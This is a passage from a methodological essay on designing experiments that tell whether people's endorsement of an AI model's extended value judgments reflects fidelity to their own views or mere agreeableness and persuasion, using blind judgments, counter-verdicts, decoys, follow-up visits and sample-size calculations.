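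L. A. Paul's work raises a further problem, because an experience sometimes changes the values people use to judge it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes such experiences as changing both what people know and their core preferences or goals. One of Paul's examples is the choice to become a vampire. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Transformative Experience* explains, nobody can know beforehand what this would be like, and the experience could change how much they value the result. A contented vampire's advice is therefore of limited use to a human still deciding. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude that this standard gives no single answer for such choices because people might be happy either way.

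Reading a paragraph about ibuprofen changes Ruth much less. She keeps nearly all her values, remembers her first answer and can say what was wrong with it. Paul's argument is more worrying when months of conversations gradually change what a judge cares about, because her eventual approval would come from values the conversations helped create.

Researchers can ask Ruth whether she still stands by her source judgments. If she does, and can connect them to the new verdict, she has probably changed her mind within her existing outlook. If she now rejects all three, she may have become wiser, but she no longer holds the judgments that the model was supposed to extend.

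### A parallel from law

Courts face a related problem when they apply a statute to cases its drafters didn't foresee. When a later legislature approves the result or leaves it alone, lawyers disagree about whether this is evidence of what the original legislature meant.

The US Supreme Court debated this in *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987). Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employers from discriminating by race or sex, but in 1979 the Court had ruled that a private company could reserve half the places in a training programme for Black workers to correct a racial imbalance. In *Johnson*, it extended this reasoning to a public agency in California that had taken sex into account when it promoted a woman over a man with a slightly higher interview score. Congress had not overturned the 1979 decision.

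Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, took this as evidence that the Court had read the law correctly. The 1979 decision was widely publicised, so Congress could hardly have overlooked it, and no legislator had proposed a bill to reverse it. Brennan also pointed out that Congress had amended Title VII when it disagreed with an earlier ruling that an employer could exclude pregnancy from a disability plan.

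In dissent, Justice Scalia argued that the Court should ask what the law meant when Congress enacted it, not what a later Congress wanted. He added that silence is poor evidence even of what the later Congress wanted, because its members might approve of a decision but might also be unaware of it, indifferent to it, unable to agree on an alternative or afraid of the political consequences.

Scalia's first objection would apply even if a later Congress had openly approved. That Congress could pass a new law deciding what employers may do from then on, but the law wouldn't show what the Congress of 1964 meant. Likewise, Ruth's endorsement is excellent evidence of how she now wants the chatbot to behave, but weaker evidence of what her earlier judgments implied. Unlike a later Congress, though, she made those earlier judgments herself and may remember why.

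Congress's acceptance of one interpretation meant more because it had rejected another, the pregnancy ruling that Brennan used for comparison. Similarly, Ruth's yes is more informative if she has rejected other verdicts that came with equally fluent explanations.

### When is a revision learning?

The arguments on both sides suggest four conditions for treating a revision as learning. First, the judge can **restate the reason** for the revision. Ruth should be able to say in her own words what changed her mind and why it matters in this case. Taylor's examples depend on this, because Pete improves by recognising his own mistake.

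However, the condition is neither foolproof nor necessary. In the choice-blindness experiments, people gave fluent reasons for choices they had never made. Chang notes in *Putting Together Morality and Well-Being* that someone can resolve a conflict correctly without appealing to the value that makes the resolution right, such as by relying on authority. A judge who can't explain her revision may still have learned something, but researchers have less reason to think so.

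The revision should also **survive counterarguments**. Ruth should still endorse "refer him" after reading a good case for "answer him", such as the risk that the man will stop looking for a clinician and take the tablet anyway. This requirement is closer to wide reflective equilibrium, and it would identify a judgment like Thomas's that changes with the next website. But a clever argument can also lead someone to abandon a correct view, so if Ruth changes her mind again, that mainly shows her view is unsettled.

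The change of mind must also **persist**. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the best equilibrium as one that a person is no longer inclined to revise. An answer given a minute after reading an explanation can't show that a judge has reached that point. But persistence isn't enough, because the effects of persuasion and false attribution can also last for weeks.

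Finally, the opposite verdict should **not be equally persuasive**. If judges who first say "refer" switch to "answer" as readily as others switch from "answer" to "refer", their revisions probably depend on what they were shown. This condition follows from Taylor's point about reverse moves, and it rules out cases like Thomas's. It is difficult to apply to a single person, since Ruth can't respond to each verdict as though she had never seen the other, but it is easier to apply to groups of judges.

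A revision can meet all four conditions and still be weak evidence of how well the model understood the judge. If Ruth changed her mind only because she learned that ibuprofen can increase the risk of bleeding, a pharmacist's leaflet might have had the same effect. Her revision would be evidence that the model understood her values only if her earlier judgments had helped it predict how she would respond to that fact. If instead she changed her mind because the model showed her that her reason for referring the dizzy woman also applied to the man, the model had found something in her own judgments that she had missed.

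## How can a test separate fidelity from agreeableness and persuasion?

To tell fidelity apart from agreeableness and persuasion, researchers have to vary what judges see and compare the results with answers judges gave before seeing anything.

### Blind judgments and repeated cases

Researchers should store the model's verdicts and reasons before Ruth gives her blind judgments. Otherwise the model, or anyone who edits its reasons, could adjust the verdicts to fit her answers.

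Ruth should also judge a few of the new cases twice before she sees any verdict, ideally some days apart. How often she disagrees with herself shows how many mismatches to expect even from a model that understands her well. Researchers can disguise the repeats by shuffling the details, as Boerstler and colleagues did. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest also asking the same question in different words. Someone who gives different answers to an identical question may have no view on it. If their answer changes only when the question is reworded, they are probably forming a view on the spot.

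Dropping judges who contradict themselves can change the result. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from one dataset, the majority view on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. It is safer to report the results both with and without these judges.

### Which verdict does each judge see?

After the blind judgments, a computer assigns judges to groups at random:

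| Group | What the judge sees | What the group helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Asked again | The case, with no verdict | How many answers change anyway |
| Verdict only | "Refer him" | The pull of the bare verdict |
| Verdict with reasons | "Refer him" and the model's reasons | What the reasons add |
| Counter-verdict only | "Answer him" | Yes-saying, using the formula for bare verdicts |
| Counter-verdict with reasons | "Answer him" and equally well-written reasons | Whether judges are as easy to persuade of the opposite |

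A small project could keep just the two groups that see reasons.

*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) explains that participants in research on AI advice typically give their own answer, receive advice, and then give a final answer. In that study, participants also had to pick out the features that the AI had highlighted in its explanation. An endorsement test needs a similar check, since reasons can't persuade a judge who hasn't read them. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) provides a model for the "asked again" group. Participants gave a verdict on an everyday dilemma. Most then saw how other people had judged it, while a control group did an unrelated task, and everyone gave a final verdict.

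The counter-verdict needs serious arguments to support it. The same model should write the reasons for both verdicts, at the same length and with the same freedom to cite Ruth's earlier answers. The reasons for "answer him" could include that Ruth let the chatbot tell someone with a cold the daily limit on paracetamol, and that a man in pain late at night may get no other advice. The facts on both sides must be accurate, because some judges will act on them.

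Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, shows how to check that two texts are comparable. Yan gave trainee teachers good and misleading advice about classroom problems. Seven experts rated the advice beforehand, and the misleading texts averaged 4.31 out of 5 for surface plausibility and 4.16 for how well their language matched the good texts.

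Researchers should match the two cases in style, length and number of claims but let their content differ, even if that makes one more convincing. If "refer him" does follow from Ruth's judgments, the honest case for it should be stronger, and weakening it until the two sides balance would remove the difference the researchers want to detect.

### Decoys, hidden authorship and a choice

The counter-verdict can't show whether the model needed Ruth's judgments. To test this, researchers can run the same method on another judge's source judgments and show Ruth the result as a decoy. Tom, for example, referred only the man who asked what "benign" meant. A model extending his judgments might conclude that a chatbot should leave test results to clinicians but answer questions about tablets, so the decoy verdict would be to answer the man with back pain.

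Suppose Ruth endorses 83% of the verdicts based on her own judgments and 80% of those based on Tom's. Her judgments then contributed very little to the 83%. Researchers should look separately at the cases where the two sets of verdicts differ, because where they agree, Ruth can only tell them apart by the reasons given.

*Less Is Personal* (2026), a study of language models that adapt to individual users, comes closest to this design. It compared outputs based on a user's own profile with several controls. The tightest control replaced a record in the profile with another user's record on similar content, and the loosest swapped the whole profile. People judged the outputs blind for qualities such as consistency with the user's style. In an endorsement test, a similarly tight control would be a decoy from someone who agreed with Ruth on every source case but one.

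The screen should not say whose judgments a verdict came from. A heading such as "Based on your answers" could encourage the Barnum effect, which *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) links to people's belief that feedback is tailored to them. Researchers can hide the source without lying by telling Ruth at the start that some verdicts come from her answers and some from other people's, and that she will learn which at the end. If they mislead her about the source, they should explain this afterwards, as Wu did with the annotators whose choices were swapped.

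On some cases, Ruth should choose between candidates instead of saying yes or no. She sees the extension of her own judgments and a decoy in random order, and picks the one closer to her view, or neither. Someone who tends to agree can't agree with both, and vague wording no longer helps a candidate if both are vague.

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could imitate one of the researchers. Friends and colleagues chatted with two participants, labelled only X and Y, and had to pick out the real person. They chose the researcher over the model in 13 of 20 rounds. When the model and a friend of the researcher both imitated the researcher, the judges mistook the model for the researcher in 7 of 10 rounds. Neither result differs reliably from chance, so the study's design is more useful than its results. Endorsement tests could usefully make a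 similar comparison, between how well the model and a friend of Ruth's predict her judgments.

### Does answering first make people defend their answer?

Judges who answer first may defend their answer, either to seem consistent or because they have thought harder about the case.

To measure the combined effect, a separate random group gives verdicts without first making blind judgments. If 88% of this group's answers endorse the extension, compared with 83% in the group that answered first, then answering first lowered endorsement by 5 points. Because the groups are random, the first group's blind agreement of 62% is also a fair estimate for the second. The endorsement gap would be 26 points for people who hadn't answered first, compared with 21 for those who had.

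The evidence is mixed on how large this effect might be. In Yan's experiment, some trainee teachers were randomly assigned to record their own answer before seeing the AI's advice. When the advice was misleading, their odds of getting both the plan and the reason right were 1.9 times those of the group that saw the advice first. When the advice was good, their odds were about 18% lower, though that difference could be due to chance. But in an experiment with 260 people, *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* found almost no benefit. Of those who judged first, 21.1% went along with at least one of three wrong AI assessments, compared with 24.2% of those who saw the assessments first.

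Political scientists have tested on a larger scale whether asking people for their opinion before an experiment, as well as after, biases the results. In *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias*, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston found little or no bias. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, repeated the comparison with 13,163 people and found that asking first made measured effects slightly but consistently smaller. They still recommend asking first in most cases, because the gain in precision outweighs the bias.

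Jordan and colleagues also mention an experiment by Clifford and colleagues in which many people whose answers had changed said their opinions had not, so a stored blind judgment is better evidence than Ruth's memory.

### Comparing conversion in both directions

The earlier example had 100 judgments, of which 62 matched the extension blind and 83 endorsed it after the judges read the reasons. Suppose a second random group gives another 100 judgments with the same 62–38 split, but sees the counter-verdict with reasons. This time 51 judgments endorse the verdict shown:

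| | Extension shown | Counter-verdict shown |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with it beforehand | 62 | 38 |
| Of these, still endorsed it | 59 | 35 |
| Disagreed with it beforehand | 38 | 62 |
| Of these, switched to endorse it | 24 (63%) | 16 (26%) |
| Total endorsements | 83 | 51 |

The 83 endorsements should be interpreted cautiously because the opposite verdict received 51. The two figures add up to 134, so many judges would have accepted whichever verdict they saw, either because they were persuaded or because they tend to say yes.

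Judges were much more likely to switch to the extension than away from it. If yes-saying or a general openness to argument were the whole explanation, the two rates should have been similar. The difference is evidence that the extension appealed to something these judges already cared about, and it is stronger evidence if decoys from other judges converted them less often.

Some of the difference arises because fewer answers start out against the extension than for it. Suppose that in the "asked again" group, 6 answers in 100 switch to the extension's side without any prompting and 6 switch away from it. That is 16% of the 38 answers that were against the extension and 10% of the 62 that were for it. Subtracting these rates leaves about 47 points for the extension and 16 for the counter-verdict, so the asymmetry remains in this example. The 38 dissenting answers could also come from judges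 who felt less sure, which researchers can check by recording confidence with each blind judgment.

Differences in the quality of the reasons are a bigger worry. Suppose each verdict, shown without reasons, converts 26% of the judges who disagree with it. Vivid, specific reasons for "refer him" might raise its rate to 63%, while dull reasons for "answer him" add nothing. The table would look the same, but the asymmetry would reflect the quality of the writing.

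The verdict-only groups would show that the asymmetry came entirely from the reasons, but not whether the reasons for "refer him" were better reasons or just better written. To find out, researchers can have several models write the case for each verdict and ask outside readers, who don't know which verdict is the extension, to rate the writing. If the asymmetry remains when the case for the counter-verdict is better written, the quality of the writing can't explain it.

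### A counterargument and a second visit

A random half of the judges should next read a good argument against their decision. This includes judges who rejected the verdict, since rejections can be fragile too. Some judges will change their minds anyway, as about a third of participants did when Tamura and colleagues challenged their judgments, so the useful comparison is between judges who agreed with the extension all along and those who converted to it. If 50 of the 59 who agreed all along keep their answer but only 10 of the 24 converts do, most of the conversions were shallow.

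Several weeks later, all the judges answer the cases again without seeing any verdict. A lasting change in their answers proves little by itself, because persuasion can last for weeks in either direction. The chatbot in Teng and colleagues' experiment had a lasting effect whether it argued for strictness or leniency. Lyu and colleagues interpret persistence as a sign that people internalised the arguments, but their two groups internalised opposite principles.

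Researchers should therefore compare how long the two kinds of conversion last. If 18 of the 24 conversions to the extension remain after a month but only 4 of the 16 conversions to the counter-verdict do, the extension probably fits the judges' other views better. If the same share of each remains, checking again after a month has added little evidence about fidelity.

The second visit can also include new cases that depend on the same consideration, such as a woman who asks whether she can take an allergy tablet with her sleeping pills. If Ruth learned that the chatbot can't check what else a person takes, she should now apply this herself. But a persuasive argument can also influence judgments on other topics. In a second experiment by Lyu and colleagues, the moral principles people had picked up from the model affected their views on social policies. So the new cases also need the comparison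 with the counter-verdict group.

### Judges who do not come back

Participants drop out of studies that require repeated sessions. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, 1,227 people passed the attention checks, but only 404 completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five. Those who return may be more patient or more sympathetic to the project than those who don't.

Teng and colleagues lost only 6 of their 53 participants. The average initial ratings of those who left and those who stayed were almost identical, at 6.02 and 6.06. This suggests that the two groups started with similar views, but six people are too few to rule out important differences, and people who start with similar views may still respond differently to persuasion.

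When some judges don't return, researchers should report the range of possible endorsement rates for the whole group as well as the rate among those who did. Suppose they invite 100 original judges to review one verdict, 70 return, and 58 endorse it. The endorsement rate among those who returned is 83%. If none of the other 30 would have endorsed it, the rate for the whole group would be 58%, and if all of them would have, it would be 88%.

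If judges drop out before random assignment, the groups remain comparable, though they may no longer represent everyone who supplied source judgments. But if judges quit after assignment because a counter-verdict annoyed them, those who stay in that group will be unusually agreeable, which biases the comparison. Researchers should therefore assign groups only after judges return, and shouldn't replace missing judges with new recruits.

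### Scoring verdicts made from pooled judgments

Researchers should score pooled verdicts against individual blind judgments and, separately, against the majority's. They should also report the highest individual score that any verdicts could get. If the majorities on three cases are 60%, 75% and 90%, that maximum is their average, 75%, so an individual score of 70% would be very good.

Judges should say separately whether they hold the pooled verdict themselves and whether it fairly represents the group. If 60 of 100 judges would at first refer the man, and 85 say afterwards that "refer him" is their own view, at least 25 of the 40 who disagreed must have switched. If the 85 had said only that the verdict fairly represented the group, there would be no reason to think anyone had switched.

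Decoy verdicts can come from another group's pooled judgments, or from the same group with some members left out, as Bakker and colleagues did with their consensus statements. If people endorse a verdict just as often when the model never saw their judgments, their endorsement is weak evidence that the verdict represents them.

### How many judgments does the test need?

Suppose 74% of judgments endorse the bare verdict and 83% endorse it with reasons. To detect such a difference between two groups of equal size, each group needs about this many independent judgments:

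n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two endorsement rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which limits how often chance alone would produce a positive result. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, meaning that the test would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. With these rates:

n = 7.84 × (0.74 × 0.26 + 0.83 × 0.17) ÷ 0.09² ≈ 323

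Smaller differences take many more judgments to detect. Telling 83% from 88%, as in the example of judges who didn't answer first, takes about 774 judgments per group. Telling a conversion rate of 63% from one of 26% would take only about 25 judgments of each kind, though only judgments that initially differed from the verdict shown count.

"Independent" is an important condition, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. If each judge gives m answers and stays in one group throughout, researchers have to multiply the number of judgments by the design effect:

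Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

In the experiment by Tamura and colleagues, 130 people each judged two dilemmas. The intraclass correlation (ICC), which measures how similar one person's answers are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, was 0.227. The 260 answers therefore provided only about as much information as 212 independent ones.

An endorsement test might have a different ICC, but 0.227 is a reasonable figure for planning. If each judge reviews 10 cases, each group needs 99 judges to provide about 983 judgments. Doubling the cases to 20 saves only 13 judges per group. Alternatively, researchers can assign each case separately, so that Ruth sees an extended verdict on one and a counter-verdict on the next. This usually requires fewer judges, but a bad explanation on one case could make her suspicious of the next.

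Blind judgments also save money because a study that collects them needs fewer participants. Jordan and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting a small effect takes about 1,000 people when researchers ask only afterwards, but 200 to 600 when they also ask beforehand.

### Which controls have researchers already combined?

Researchers have tried nearly every part of this test, but in separate studies:

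| Study | Useful controls | What it lacked as an endorsement test |
|---|---|---|
| Chan, Di and colleagues | Participants answered before seeing their digital twin's prediction | No opposite answers, decoys or later repeat |
| Krügel and colleagues | Opposite verdicts, with and without reasons, from two named sources | No blind judgments or source judgments |
| Venerina and colleagues | Verdicts with and without reasons, and a group with no outside influence | No verdicts based on participants' own judgments |
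| Schroeder and colleagues | A group without suggestions, and suggestions with and without an AI label | No source judgments or opposite suggestions |
| Lyu and colleagues | Blind judgments, opposed chatbots and a repeat two weeks later | No verdicts based on participants' own judgments |
| Yan | Random order of judgment and advice, good and bad advice in similar language, and a later test | Experts supplied the right answers |
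| *Less Is Personal* | Decoys from other users, with blind ratings | Tested outputs for style and task performance, not value judgments |
| Wellyanto and colleagues | Hidden authorship and a forced choice | Friends and colleagues judged, not the person imitated |

No published study appears to have asked original judges for blind judgments on new cases and then randomly shown them either extended verdicts or counter-verdicts with comparable reasons, let alone added decoys and a later visit. Chan, Di and colleagues had already collected blind answers from the right people, and could have run much of the test by showing some of them another person's twin.

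### What should a report state?

The headline should never give an endorsement rate alone. For the invented example, the headline could read: "The model's verdicts matched 62% of the judges' own answers. After reading the reasons, judges endorsed 83% of its verdicts, but a similar group endorsed 51% of the opposite verdicts."

The rest of the report should include:

- how many original judges the researchers invited, how many returned at each stage, and the range of results that the missing judges allow
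- how the researchers chose the new cases, and how similar these were to the source cases
- the judges' self-consistency, and the score from always giving the most common answer
- the exact question the judges answered, and what they knew about where the verdict came from
- endorsement rates for every group, including decoys, and for judges who gave no blind judgment
- conversion rates in both directions, as counts as well as percentages
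- the full text of both sets of reasons, who or what wrote them, and how readers rated them
- how many conversions survived a counterargument and the later visit
- for pooled verdicts, the match with individuals and with the majority
- the number of judges as well as the number of judgments.

Before collecting data, researchers should decide which comparison matters most and what result would count against the extension, because with this many groups, some comparison will probably look favourable by chance.
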